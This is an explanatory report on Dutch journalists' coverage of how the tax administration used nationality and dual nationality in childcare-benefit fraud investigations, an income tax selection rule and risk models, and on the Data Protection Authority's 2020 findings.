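# Jan Kleinnijenhuis's reporting on nationality and dual nationality in Dutch tax and benefit checks

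## The journalists, the childcare benefit and the first reports on second nationality

Jan Kleinnijenhuis is a journalist at the Dutch newspaper Trouw (not the communication scientist of the same name). In 2019 and 2020, he and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) had used people's nationality, including any second nationality, in choosing whom to check. Their reports were part of longer-running coverage of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

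Dutch tax and benefit checks used nationality in three separate practices, though press accounts often describe them as one. A fixed rule selected income tax returns, a benefits fraud team ran searches, and a self-learning model scored applications for childcare benefit. The three practices used different data and affected different people. The reporting began with the fraud team and a childminding agency in Eindhoven.

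### Childcare benefit and the hunt for fraud

Parents in the Netherlands pay a nursery or childminder themselves and, if they work or study, get part of the money back from the state. The state pays from about a third to 96 per cent of the hourly price, depending on income, for at most 230 hours per child per month. Until the end of 2020, the Benefits division (Toeslagen) of the tax administration handled the benefit. It paid an advance based on what parents had filled in and checked the claim afterwards. If the paperwork fell short, parents had to repay money, often far more than the amount in doubt. Until October 2019 the division, with the backing of the highest administrative court, held that a family could lose the entire benefit over a missing signature or an unpaid personal contribution.

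Paying benefits first and checking later also makes fraud easier. In 2013 RTL Nieuws revealed that a gang had got Bulgarians to register briefly at a Dutch address, apply for backdated housing and healthcare benefits, and leave before anyone checked. The fraud involved some 800 people and about four million euros over six years, and did not involve childcare benefit. But politicians had been pressing for a harder line on fraud since about 2011, and they now had the "Bulgarian fraud" as an example. That same year the tax administration set up a fraud team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to find people who organised fraud for others. In childcare the team looked for them among agencies and nurseries, and when it suspected one of these businesses, the customers came under suspicion too.

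Uijlenbroek, who ran the tax administration from 2017 to January 2020, told a parliamentary committee in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020) that reclaims, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros, had plunged families into poverty. Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP who had pursued the case for years, described seized cars, docked wages and lost homes in *De (on)betrouwbare overheid* (2020), and put the number of parents affected at more than 25,000. By July 2022 the state had compensated just over 22,000, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office knew about ethnic profiling; no criminal consequences, says court* (2022). Nationality does not explain all of this harm. According to an early estimate, about 2,200 families were victims of the fraud team, while roughly 8,000 parents were affected only by the all-or-nothing rule.

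### Eindhoven and Almere

Trouw and RTL Nieuws had been writing about the affair since September 2018. On 20 May 2019 they reported that the Dutch privacy regulator, the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), was investigating whether the Benefits division had used parents' second nationality to decide whose childcare benefit to stop. Two complaints had prompted the inquiry, according to the tax publisher Nextens's summary of the joint investigation. One came from a childminding agency in Eindhoven, which matched parents with people who look after children at home. In 2016 the agency had discovered that officials kept parents' second nationality in an Excel file. The other complaint came from a nursery in Almere where half of the parents had lost the benefit. Nearly all of those who lost it were of foreign descent.

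The regulator, the AP, received its first tip in April 2017, two years before the articles appeared, and had put questions to the division by that summer. In a letter of 18 July 2017, officials answered that they held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The first statement was wrong, because the system still held the second nationality of people who had applied before 2014. Officials discussed this with the AP when it visited the division on 25 April 2019, and corrected the letter on 8 May, twelve days before the two newsrooms published.

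The Eindhoven story rested on documents. According to the IT trade magazine Computable, the reporters had Excel files from the tax administration that contained the second nationality, as well as written answers from the AP. An internal review that officials finished on 7 June 2019, the Belastingdienst's *Review en feitenrelaas onderzoeksaanpak CAF 11* (2019), shows where such a file came from. It started with the municipal health service, which in 2011 had reported on 31 of the agency's childminders around Rotterdam and judged 19 of them negatively, for such things as missing certificates of good conduct and poor Dutch. (The fraud team's case description misdated this inspection to early 2013. By then the same service was complimenting the agency on its improvements.)

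On 27 September 2013 a checker at the Benefits division submitted a query, a request for selected data about a group of people from the administration's systems. The checker asked for the parents' names, addresses, dates of birth, incomes, benefit amounts and bank accounts, as well as "nationality 1", "nationality 2" and any date of immigration. The checker then combined and analysed the resulting Excel files, and in October chose 16 childminders for unannounced visits. The reasons on record are high hours, family ties between parent and childminder, and care at the parent's own address, and do not include nationality.

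In the summer of 2014 the division stopped the benefit of every parent in the case who was still receiving it, which was 235 out of 302 according to *Factsheets over CAF 11* (2019), a set of briefing notes for the state secretary. The division pursued the other 67 over earlier years. In February 2015 officials concluded that they had no fraud case against the agency. Parents filed 472 objections and requests for review, and the division eventually agreed with the parent in 217 of them and partly agreed in 34. The number of parents who had done anything wrong is less clear than the press suggested. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reported that officials admitted there was fraud in just 27 cases, whereas Nextens reported that the division was right to stop the benefit in 27 cases. These claims differ because a parent can lack a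 contract or a receipt without having cheated anyone.

By the division's count, 173 of the 302 parents were both Turkish and Dutch, 25 were only Turkish and 57 were only Dutch. The division stopped the benefit of those who were only Dutch, nearly one parent in five, along with everyone else's. This limits what the Excel file can prove. Officials had asked for second nationality and had it while they assessed the agency, but they did not then single out the dual nationals among its customers. If nationality made a difference in Eindhoven, it was earlier, when officials were deciding whether the agency as a whole looked suspicious.

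The evidence from Almere is weaker. In 2018 the division withdrew the benefit from half the parents at a nursery there on suspicion of fraud, and the nursery noticed that these parents were of foreign descent. Neither Nextens nor DutchNews.nl gives the background of the half who kept it, so it is unclear whether the division singled out families of foreign descent or whether most of the nursery's customers were of foreign descent. The pattern was still a good reason for a regulator to investigate.

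The AP told the reporters that data revealing race or ethnicity may not be used except in narrowly defined cases, but that it had no simple answer on how nationality relates to ethnicity. It added that unequal treatment can also be discrimination on other grounds. It said an organisation may use computers and large files to map risks, as long as a human is involved between the output and the decision. This last point hardly arose in Eindhoven, where people had ordered the data and read the spreadsheet themselves.

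### What officials answered

In reply to questions from Trouw and RTL Nieuws in April 2019, the tax administration said that nationality played no part in how it weighed suspicions of fraud or in what followed. It also denied that the fraud team's cases were selected by ethnic background or second nationality. According to Nextens, it did concede that it used nationality data in checks, and said that second nationality came in automatically from the population register. Nextens objected that the register had not recorded second nationality since 2015, but that does not matter for a search made in 2013. The main problem was the query itself, in which an official had explicitly asked for both nationalities.

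The director of the Benefits division gave another explanation at a meeting with people involved in the case on 15 May. A Bulgarian agency will probably have many Bulgarian customers, the director said, and the one in Eindhoven had a Turkish link, so the parents tended to share a background. It was "more consequence than cause", in the words Computable quoted. This is a reasonable explanation of why the parents were mostly Turkish-Dutch, but it doesn't explain why anyone looking for fraud needed the nationality column.

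The day after publication, the matter reached the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, stood in for his state secretary (junior minister), Menno Snel, who was abroad. According to the record of the *Vragenuur* (question hour), the Socialist MP Renske Leijten said the tax administration had admitted the previous Friday that it could not guarantee that nobody had deliberately looked at people's background. She asked whether the minister could rule it out. Hoekstra answered that, as a matter of policy, the cabinet rejected every form of ethnic profiling, but he did not address what had happened. He promised a letter and an investigation into the facts. Farid Azarkan, an MP for DENK, reminded him that the party had asked the same thing a year and a half earlier.

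Hoekstra also distinguished between two kinds of checks, which much later coverage failed to do. Ordinary applications first went through an automated assessment, which flagged, for instance, a family living more than 100 kilometres from its nursery. The Eindhoven and Almere cases, he said, were investigations into suspected organised abuse. He was right to separate the two, though the automated side, a risk-classification model, also turned out to have a problem with nationality.

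In July an MP introduced a motion in the Tweede Kamer asking the cabinet to ensure that the tax administration "no longer" used dual nationality as a risk indicator in granting benefits. The words "no longer" implied that it had done so, which officials had denied in the spring. The motion covered only benefits. The following May it emerged, as Nextens reported, that a second nationality had also been a factor in selecting tax returns.

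### The emails of June 2019

Within three weeks of the first articles, the account inside the administration had changed. Snel was due to write to parliament on 11 June, and officials spent the first days of the month working out what had happened in Eindhoven. Accountants later reconstructed that period for the Ministry of Finance from emails and interviews, in a draft dated September 2021. One official told them that a meeting on 4 June was the first time anyone confirmed that staff had deliberately requested second nationality, rather than just receiving it with other data. Former members of the fraud team firmly denied having profiled anyone by ethnicity. They said they had been looking for "homogeneity", because a group of customers with a great deal in common could point to organised fraud. On 7 June the division's managers told staff to stop requesting nationality in queries immediately.

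The next day, a Saturday, officials exchanged emails under the subject line "ethnic profiling". They discussed whether staff had requested data on nationality, and someone asked why. The general director of the Benefits division replied that nationality had not been the reason for starting. According to the director, a query then looked for further signs of organised abuse, such as high hours, many family ties or other marks of homogeneity, and nationality was also "on the table" at that stage.

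This contradicts the assurance given in April that nationality had played no part, though it is not an admission that anyone chose parents by descent. Officials knew of the contradiction. They wrote in their briefing for Snel that the answers to the press no longer seemed correct, since every query from 2013 onwards had included first and second nationality. They also found that in July 2013 the government had mistakenly told Omtzigt that it could not break certain figures down by nationality, when it could have done so with a query.

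In the briefing, officials could neither rule out nor confirm ethnic profiling, and they expected the AP to clarify the matter. They also found no objective evidence for the theory that a homogeneous group is suspicious. Staff had based that theory partly on the Bulgarian affair, in which the fraud was concentrated among people of one nationality in a single Rotterdam apartment block. In a letter of 11 June, Snel told parliament that the division recorded nationality because the right to benefits depends on lawful residence, and that staff would lose access to the old data on second nationality that summer.

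### Kleinnijenhuis on the withheld files

Five months later Kleinnijenhuis (2019), in *Staatssecretaris Snel misleidt de Kamer in toeslagenaffaire*, accused Snel of keeping crucial documents from parliament. Trouw and RTL Nieuws had obtained the fraud team's confidential evaluations from 2015. Kleinnijenhuis read them as showing that the team's approach had gone completely wrong and harmed large numbers of innocent citizens. In nearly every case the division had stopped parents' benefits without conclusive proof that the childcare agency had committed fraud. He added that courts later convicted some of the agencies, though it was unclear whether parents could have known what was going on. Snel had always maintained that he had received no outside signals of mistakes in cases other than Eindhoven. Kleinnijenhuis wrote that the evaluations meant the administration itself had known since early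 2015. A spokesman replied that the ministry had not had these cases in mind when it refused to hand over documents, and pointed to inquiries that were still running.

The article also shows that the reporters combined leaks with formal requests for government documents. In September 2018, after internal papers had surfaced in parents' court cases, officials began moving files to a secured IT environment. The two newsrooms requested and obtained the inventory of that environment, which Kleinnijenhuis used as proof that Snel was withholding papers. Meanwhile, the administration searched for the source of the leaks. Omtzigt said in a lecture that it had identified one whistleblower and given him notice. He also named Klein and Kleinnijenhuis among the handful of people whose questions had exposed the affair, and complained that most of the Dutch press had meekly followed the ministry's communications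 department.

Kleinnijenhuis's article is about officials who stopped benefits and a state secretary who withheld the record, and its body doesn't mention nationality or algorithms. Trouw covered nationality in a separate article based on hundreds of released documents. The headline of that article quotes an official as "now looking at a Ghana population after all". According to its introduction, the tax administration knew how sensitive such searches were and carried them out anyway.

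The requests for documents were still producing new material in July 2022, when the two newsrooms obtained another 1,100 pages. DutchNews.nl reported that the pages appeared to show officials had long known that Eindhoven was far from the only such case and had wanted to keep the affair small. Omtzigt said the papers showed that officials continually failed to tell parliament the truth. Leijten, who had sat on the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020, concluded that the committee had not received everything.

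The government still denied that caseworkers had selected people by second nationality. In its reply that September, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2022), it said that caseworkers could see an applicant's second nationality on their screens, but that the AP had not found that they used it to select people. The denial concerns the staff who handled individual claims. The reply's only statement about the fraud team is that the team had investigated several agencies whose owners or customers had a migration background, following outside reports of abuse.

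## The income tax rule that counted a second nationality

The government's denials concerned benefits. In income tax, the administration admitted in 2020 that a second nationality had helped to decide whom it checked. Trouw and RTL Nieuws reported the admission on 11 May 2020. They wrote that a selection rule had put more than 11,000 people through extra checks between 2012 and 2015, and that a second nationality was one of its five criteria. Trouw's headline called it ethnic profiling "after all".

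The rule applied to requests for a provisional assessment, which lets taxpayers who expect a refund get the money in advance. The administration cannot check every request by hand, so software first checks them all against a series of selection rules. Officials write these rules based on the law, sample checks and their own experience. A simple rule might select requests with a deduction above a certain amount.

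### All five criteria at once

Eight parties in the Tweede Kamer sent questions about the rule. The two state secretaries for finance, Hans Vijlbrief and Alexandra van Huffelen, answered them on 13 October 2020 in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). They confirmed that the rule selected a request only if it met all five criteria.

Suppose two neighbours earn the same wage and claim the same deductions, and both of their requests meet the other four criteria. One neighbour is only Dutch, while the other is Dutch and Turkish. The rule selects only the second neighbour's request. A third neighbour, also Dutch and Turkish, claims much smaller deductions and so does not meet one of the other criteria. The rule does not select this request.

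Because the rule required all five criteria, a second nationality was never enough on its own to trigger a check. But no one the rule selected would have been selected if they had been only Dutch. Describing nationality as "one of five criteria" wrongly suggests that it was a fifth of the reason, as it would be in a points system. The first neighbour could still be selected under another rule, though none of the others for provisional assessments used nationality.

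The Christian Democrats (CDA) asked whether the checks were justified if everyone selected had met four relevant criteria, and whether the real mistake was failing to check Dutch-only taxpayers in the same position. The state secretaries replied that people with a non-Dutch nationality had a "greater chance" of being checked, and that the administration should treat equal cases equally. They added that nobody could simply assume these people had lost money, since officials changed a request only after finding something wrong in it.

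That is fair as far as the money goes, because nobody is entitled to a mistaken refund. But when two people made the same mistake, only one had to correct it, and someone whose request was in order might have to answer a letter before the administration decided on the refund. The CDA also pointed out that extra checks always turn up extra corrections. An office that checks mainly foreign nationals will find most errors among them, and may take this as proof that it was right to check them.

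### What the 11,000 counts

In their letter of 11 May 2020 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*), the state secretaries reported that the rule hit 3,403 requests in 2012, 7,644 in 2013 and 189 in 2014, or 11,236 in total. That total includes requests from people who had only a foreign nationality, but press accounts such as Deloughry's *Dutch tax authority admits singling out people with dual nationality* described them all as dual nationals. DENK asked the state secretaries to confirm that version, and they answered without saying how many of the people were Dutch. Not every hit led to a full check, because staff first selected among the hits to fit the time they had.

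According to the October answers, officials tightened the rule for the 2014 tax year because it had been selecting many requests that were unrelated to the fraud they were looking for, and that they then approved as submitted. The number of hits fell by almost 98 per cent. This suggests that most of the people selected in 2013 did not fit even the pattern of fraud that the administration itself suspected.

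The officials who handled the selected requests did not know about the nationality criterion. When they opened each file, they saw an instruction to examine the request because of possible fraud and to pay particular attention to the deductions. Not knowing about the criterion kept it from directly influencing their judgement, but it also meant that the people best placed to notice something odd about the rule couldn't see how it worked.

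### What officials were looking for

Officials had noticed a pattern of large refunds claimed wrongly by, or in the name of, people who did not live in the Netherlands. They suspected organised fraud, and thought some of these people might not know that their citizen service numbers were being used. The state has great difficulty recovering a refund from someone who has left the country or never lived there. In 2011 the government had promised parliament that it would act against this kind of fraud, and the rule followed from that promise. The state secretaries found no sign that their predecessor at the time had known about the rule itself.

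They also told the Tweede Kamer that the rule had been aimed at people with a non-Dutch nationality, and that it covered dual nationals because officials had worded it broadly. Any foreign nationality in the data counted, even alongside a Dutch one. The rule did not distinguish between countries, so Belgian nationality had the same effect as Moroccan nationality.

The explanation doesn't make the criterion look any better, though I can believe that nobody set out to target dual nationals. The suspected fraud involved people living abroad, and nationality is a poor guide to where someone lives, especially for a Dutch citizen with a second passport. It is not known whether the rule also took residence into account. The state secretaries disclosed only that the other four criteria concerned, among other things, wage data and the size of deductions. They kept the details secret so that fraudsters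 could not adapt to them, and explained the rule to MPs behind closed doors on 2 July 2020. Deloughry's list of the criteria includes "knowledge, expertise and patterns from previous years", but these are what officials draw on when they write a rule, not criteria in it.

### The letter that was wrong

After the July 2019 motion about nationality in benefits, the administration searched its other national risk models and selection rules and found this rule, although Nextens reported in May 2020 that the internal review had found nothing. In August 2019 the administration decided to leave the rule out of the software for tax year 2020. But officials overlooked that taxpayers could still request provisional assessments for 2019 and earlier, and that the software for those years still contained the rule. Without the journalists' questions, it could have stayed in use until 1 May 2021.

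The mistake then reached the director-general and parliament. In November 2019 Snel promised parliament that from January the administration would use nationality in enforcement only where a law explicitly provided for it. In the internal memo *Gebruik van nationaliteit in risicomodellen* (23 January 2020), Belastingdienst officials assured the director-general that they had phased out the only selection rule that included nationality unnecessarily. On 28 April Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer in a progress report that, following a review, the administration had removed second nationality from its risk models and selection rules and now used first nationality only where this was lawful and necessary.

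Trouw and RTL Nieuws asked about that passage the next day. While looking into it, officials discovered that the old rule was still running. They replied to the newsrooms on Friday 8 May and answered follow-up questions that Sunday. The story appeared on Monday, and the state secretaries sent parliament their correction the same day. They admitted that one rule still used first nationality without an explicit legal basis. They also withdrew the claim that a review had got rid of second nationality, which had dropped out of the rule because the population register stopped supplying it after 31 January 2015. The administration removed the rule on 15 May.

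In October the state secretaries revised the correction they had made in May. They wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatsecretarissen van Financiën* (2020) that the administration's own register of taxpayers had kept second nationalities until 23 July 2015. The rule had therefore been able to use second nationalities for almost six months longer than they had said in May.

GroenLinks, the green party, asked whether the AP would have found any of this without the journalists. The state secretaries replied only that they had sent the AP a copy of their letter, and that the AP had limited its investigation to benefits. The AP seems unlikely to have found an income tax rule through an investigation of benefits. Two newsrooms brought the rule to light by querying a single paragraph in a progress report.

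### Whether it was ethnic profiling

The state secretaries never accepted Trouw's description of the rule as ethnic profiling. In May they defined ethnic profiling as using criteria such as skin colour, nationality, ethnicity, language or religion in enforcement without an objective justification. They condemned it, and said that distinguishing by nationality was undesirable too. By their definition, the rule was ethnic profiling if it had no objective justification.

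In October, answering DENK about benefits, they wrote that checking people by nationality "is not the same as ethnic profiling". They now used a narrower definition from the AP's July 2020 report on childcare benefit, under which ethnic profiling means unlawfully processing data that reveal race or ethnic origin. Nationality does not reveal these by itself, but it can do so indirectly, depending on how and why an organisation uses it. A rule that treated all foreign nationalities alike is easier to defend under this definition than under the first.

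The state secretaries argued that the rule had met the privacy rules' requirement of a general legal basis and had broken only Snel's stricter promise from January 2020. But they also said in the same answers that the law requires processing to be necessary for a public task. They conceded that the rule had kept making a distinction that was "no longer necessary", but did not say when it had stopped being necessary. I think this is the weakest part of their defence. The AP's July report covered only benefits, so it did not settle the matter.

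In *Discriminerende risicoprofielen* (2023), Amnesty International criticises the Dutch state for holding that the use of descent as a selection criterion is not completely banned. Amnesty argues that public bodies will keep looking for room to use descent as long as the state takes that view.

### Nationality in other rules, models and registers

Officials found other selection rules that used nationality, but these had explicit legal grounds. Some applied European rules on which country insures a worker and compared the worker's nationality with a list of EU countries. Another applied the tax treaty with the United States. In two risk models, nationality appeared on an information dashboard until December 2019 but did not affect the selection. Tax helpline staff could also see it on their screens until May 2020, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021).

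The queries were harder to trace, because departments ordered them separately and old files remained. In the January 2020 memo, one directorate alone counted 43 queries that included nationality, some of which it supplied to several departments. The memo also describes a one-off pilot on hidden assets that selected a group of older people from Morocco. In another project on address fraud, staff received nationalities in broad groups such as "Dutch", "Asian" and "Arab".

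The department that built the risk models had no concrete sign of hidden bias in them, but it had not specifically checked for any. It could have tested whether people of a certain nationality got unusually high scores, but that required nationality data. Using this data was difficult under privacy law and might have conflicted with what Snel had promised. The administration was deleting the data it needed for such a test while trying to show that it did not discriminate.

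In the following months, it also emerged that staff had been typing notes about people's nationality into free-text fields in the taxpayer register. A risk model for VAT numbers searched these fields for words such as "fraud" and "carousel", though not for nationality. In January 2021, the state secretaries reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021) that a forgotten copy of the register still listed a second nationality for 1.17 million Dutch people. Three customs applications had been using that copy. By then, the administration was searching about 900 applications for nationality and related data, such as place of birth, and had found some 211 lists of risk signals in employees' personal folders.

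MPs debated this on 1 February 2021. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021), Leijten described a Rotterdam-born mother with Dutch citizenship whose file gave her first nationality as Turkish. The woman had been asking for a year how that was possible. Azarkan said that once nationality was off limits, officials had begun recording it in the free-text fields. The letters don't support his timing, since staff had been able to write notes there since about 1990. But his broader complaint, that nobody had an overview, was close to what the state secretaries had written in October.

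### Project code 1043

In the same debate Leijten brought up project code 1043 and said a great many of its victims were emailing her. Trouw had reported on it in 2020 as another disputed fraud hunt, in income tax returns, and Azarkan had asked in the Tweede Kamer (2020) why the government had kept quiet about it. Project code 1043 is easy to confuse with the nationality rule because both concerned income tax and were meant to catch organised fraud.

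Vijlbrief and Van Huffelen explained in a separate letter of 13 October, also published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatsecretarissen van Financiën* (2020), that the number was simply the next one on a list and that staff booked their hours under it. Analysts used queries to look for signs of fraud in incoming tax returns and attached a code to the suspicious ones. The code sent these returns to a special team for a manual check. The code could stay with a taxpayer for up to six years, and until early 2018 it also put the person in the administration's fraud register, the FSV.

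As far as the letters show, the nationality rule applied five fixed criteria to requests for advance refunds and left no such label behind. The state secretaries mentioned no nationality criterion when they described project 1043, nor did they mention the project when they described the rule. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), about restarting the suspended project, Vijlbrief also treated ordinary selection rules as a separate route to a check, noting that they could still select people whose code the administration had removed. On this evidence, the nationality rule and project 1043 were not connected.

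Project 1043 may still have used nationality in some other way. Its analysts worked at what officials called "the gate", where returns come in. According to the January 2020 memo, the income tax queries there included dual nationality until the end of 2016. The accounting firm PwC later found manuals that the gate's analysts had written for themselves, in which they based fraud risks partly on nationality and age. Management had never approved the manuals, and the government told the Tweede Kamer that it could not establish whether analysts had applied these risk descriptions, or which ones.

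## What the Data Protection Authority found in childcare benefit files

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) completed its report on childcare benefit, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, on 16 July 2020, more than three years after the first tip. It concluded that the Benefits division had broken privacy law by keeping second nationalities it did not need, by using nationality in its risk model, and by using nationality in fraud investigations. It also found the risk model and the fraud investigations discriminatory, but not the storage of second nationalities.

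### Three years of questions

In its letter of July 2017, the division was wrong about the stored second nationalities. It also wrongly denied selecting people for checks by nationality, although the risk model treated non-Dutch applicants as a higher risk. In July 2020 Omtzigt accused the administration of a barefaced lie. In Omtzigt and Van Huffelen's *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, Van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, replied that the staff had not knowingly misled the AP.

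Her account of how they drafted the letter only partly supports this. It had not occurred to them that entries from the old population register might still be in the system, and she found no mention of the risk model in their preparations. But they did discuss Eindhoven, and asked each other whether they had needed the parents' nationality there and been allowed to record it. A colleague answered that it did not seem necessary, and that privacy law allowed it only in narrow circumstances. The staff may well have been unaware of the stored data, but they had a specific legal doubt about Eindhoven and left it out of the letter to the regulator.

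The AP resumed its inquiry in November 2018, after pressure from parents, their representatives and MPs. It obtained papers that the administration had sent to the National Ombudsman, in which officials acknowledged that the benefits system still held old data on second nationalities. The director of the Benefits division confirmed this during the AP's visit on 25 April 2019 and told the inspectors about the risk model. The AP then widened its inquiry from second nationality to any use of nationality, and made a second visit on 27 January 2020.

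When the AP presented its report, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the tax administration had misled the authority several times. According to Nextens, Wolfsen said that officials had at first denied processing dual nationalities, and that he had threatened them with fines. Their attitude improved only after new state secretaries took office. Van Huffelen attributed part of the delay to extra checks officials had introduced to make sure their answers were correct.

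### The second nationalities left in the system

Until January 2014, the Dutch population register recorded any other nationality a Dutch citizen held, and the benefits system copied these entries. That system had started in 2010 with the details of everyone living in the Netherlands, whether or not they had ever claimed a benefit. The new population register listed Dutch citizens only as Dutch, but nobody removed the old entries from the benefits system.

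The Data Protection Authority reported that the system still listed 1.4 million people with two nationalities on 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The administration could no longer work out how many of these people were Dutch applicants for childcare benefit, and the figure does not mean that officials had profiled 1.4 million parents.

Officials began deleting the entries in the summer of 2019. On 12 January 2020, 110,000 people still had entries, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. By April about 370 were left, and officials finished the deletion on 30 June.

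The AP accepted that the division needed to know some people's nationality. Foreign applicants are entitled to childcare benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the conditions for that depend partly on nationality. EU citizens must be registered with a Dutch municipality, while most people from outside the EU need a residence permit. But Dutch citizens meet this requirement by being Dutch, whether or not they have a second nationality, so the division had no reason to keep a record of their second nationality.

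### Monthly counts by nationality

The fraud investigations used nationality in several ways. On 9 July 2013, in the year of the Bulgarian affair, an official at the Benefits division ordered a monthly list of the nationality of everyone connected with a benefit, including partners, children and housemates. Staff could compare two lists to see whether applications from people of one nationality had suddenly risen. The administration told the AP that a rise could lead to an investigation only if there were other signs, such as login details or citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case.

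In one email, an employee asked colleagues about Bulgarian and Romanian applications and mentioned a plan to list the 2014 applications by "ethnicity". The employee wanted to compare that list with the latest one for 2013 and see if anything looked odd. The administration told the AP that the employee had meant nationality, and the AP accepted this.

The AP could not establish whether staff had really received the list every month, when this stopped or what they did with it, because the official responsible had deleted the queries. The official gave the GDPR as the reason. Only one result survived, in a copy kept by another employee.

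### Queries after a tip

When the division received a tip about a childcare business, it ran a query on the parents, as it had in Eindhoven. From 2014, staff summarised the results in a "quick scan", an internal report that included a table of the parents' nationalities. They then discussed the case at a fortnightly meeting and relied mainly on their own experience to decide what to do next.

The administration defended the table with the homogeneity theory, which held that a shared nationality, like family ties or a shared neighbourhood, could point to organised fraud. One employee told the AP that he checked the data for anything that stood out and looked for characteristics the parents shared, which could include culture or nationality.

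A quick scan from 2016, included in the annexes to the AP's report, shows how little the table could contribute. It concerns a childminding agency whose customers lived mostly in and around Spijkenisse, near Rotterdam. Inspectors had found that the agency hardly ever held progress meetings with its childminders and that some contracts were incomplete. The table lists 96.1 per cent of the parents as Dutch and nine other nationalities at 0.2 per cent each, including Togolese, Eritrean and Latvian. The author recommended a full investigation for a reason unrelated to the table, which was that the agency barely supervised its childminders.

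Staff collected nationality in such cases because it was on the standard form. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 they ran 213 queries, all of which returned nationality, whether or not anyone had asked for it. The administration did not say how many parents these queries covered, because counting them would have meant opening all 213 files.

The AP read the minutes of the fortnightly meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced what happened next to a business and its customers. But staff had not kept minutes before 2018. In April 2018 an employee who doubted that nationality was of any use reported that it would no longer appear in quick scans. Nearly all the minutes available to the AP therefore date from after this change, so they are little help in judging the earlier years. In November 2020 Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that it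 was no longer possible to find out how far nationality had helped to detect fraud, because staff had never recorded this.

The division changed its standard form in February 2019, and its managers formally ended requests for nationality data that June. But in June 2020, weeks before the AP finished, the administration reported that an old query was still running and returning nationality, and then found three more. According to Van Huffelen's letter of 17 July to the Tweede Kamer, these three queries monitored activity or payments abroad, and staff no longer used the results. The AP left the late discoveries out of its report to avoid delaying it.

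### The Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches

In January 2014 the Benefits division requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality, including dual nationals, who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. This is presumably the "Ghana population" in Trouw's headline. The case had begun when income tax officials noticed that up to 40 people a day were filing returns from a single IP address, which they linked to a Ghanaian institution in the south-east of Amsterdam. The returns came from 120 to 150 people in all, and nearly every one claimed a deduction for gifts that was demonstrably wrong. The official who reported the case told the AP that the suspicion was that someone was exploiting Ghanaians, rather than that Ghanaians were committing fraud.

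The Benefits division could have checked whether those 120 to 150 people also received childcare benefit. Instead it pulled data on 6,047 people. The AP never found out why, and the division no longer had any papers about the original tip.

The AP describes all 6,047 people as applicants for childcare benefit, but it also describes a query that covered applicants for any benefit. The only surviving count by nationality, which the AP printed as an annex, lists only 127 Ghanaians with childcare benefit in 2014. That count probably lists most people with both Dutch and Ghanaian nationality as Dutch, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is so wide that the 6,047 probably include many people who received only other benefits, such as healthcare benefit.

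The quick scan could not establish whether any abuse was connected with nationality or with place, but suggested place was more likely because of where most of the applicants lived. The administration later conceded that selecting people by nationality alone had been disproportionate. It also said it had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants any further, but the AP could not confirm this.

The Bulgarian search followed in February 2014, after the tax administration's criminal investigation service, the FIOD, reported that two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again. The division requested data on every Bulgarian who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013 (from 1 June), a total of 363 people.

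This search seems to have led officials to decide to send a "counter letter" to 246 of the 363 people, presumably asking them to come to a tax office and show their papers. An evaluation that the administration gave the AP in June 2020 described those 246, about two in three, as risky. The AP does not explain what made them risky, whether the letters went out or how many of the claims were wrong, so the figure is evidence of how widely officials suspected fraud, but not of how much there was.

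### Whether nationality reveals ethnic origin

The AP first had to decide whether nationality fell under the GDPR's ban on using data that reveal race or ethnic origin.

The Data Protection Authority (AP) decided that nationality alone is not specially protected data. Nationality is a legal status, and countries have different rules on whether people can give one up or hold several. Someone who is only Dutch may well have foreign parents. But nationality becomes specially protected if an organisation combines it with other data, such as a person's place of birth or photograph, uses it to distinguish people by ethnic origin, or could reasonably have foreseen that effect. The AP found no evidence of any of this. It reasoned that the purpose of the fraud investigations had been to measure homogeneity.

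This is the most debatable step in the report. In 2016 the AP had treated nationality as racial data when an organisation used it to screen candidates. The template for the quick scans also once had a line for "culture". The administration said that staff had left it blank in practice, but it had found entries in a few older case descriptions that suggested an estimate of homogeneity. Investigators who look for people with a shared culture or nationality come close to looking for an ethnic group.

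In an annex, the AP goes further and states that the division cannot have engaged in ethnic profiling in the GDPR's sense, because it did not have the necessary data on race or ethnic origin. This is hard to reconcile with the AP's own view that nationality can be such data in some contexts. The AP is more careful about racial discrimination, saying that the evidence was insufficient. Van Huffelen put this more firmly when she told parliament that, according to the AP, there had been no ethnic profiling or racial discrimination.

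### Unlawful and improper

Since the ban did not apply, the AP turned to the ordinary rules. A public body may use personal data if this is necessary for a task it has by law. Paying out benefits and fighting benefit fraud are both such tasks, so the AP had to decide whether using the data was necessary for them. It asked whether the intrusion was proportionate to the aim and whether the division could have achieved the same aim less intrusively.

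The risk model failed because it checked only whether an applicant was Dutch. Many foreigners are just as entitled to the benefit, and an indicator that included their right to live in the Netherlands would have been more accurate. The monthly counts failed because staff could have waited until they had a concrete reason to check a particular nationality. The AP found nothing in the benefits legislation or the division's own files to suggest that nationality helped to detect fraud in the queries after a tip. The administration could not show this either, and admitted that it had gone too far.

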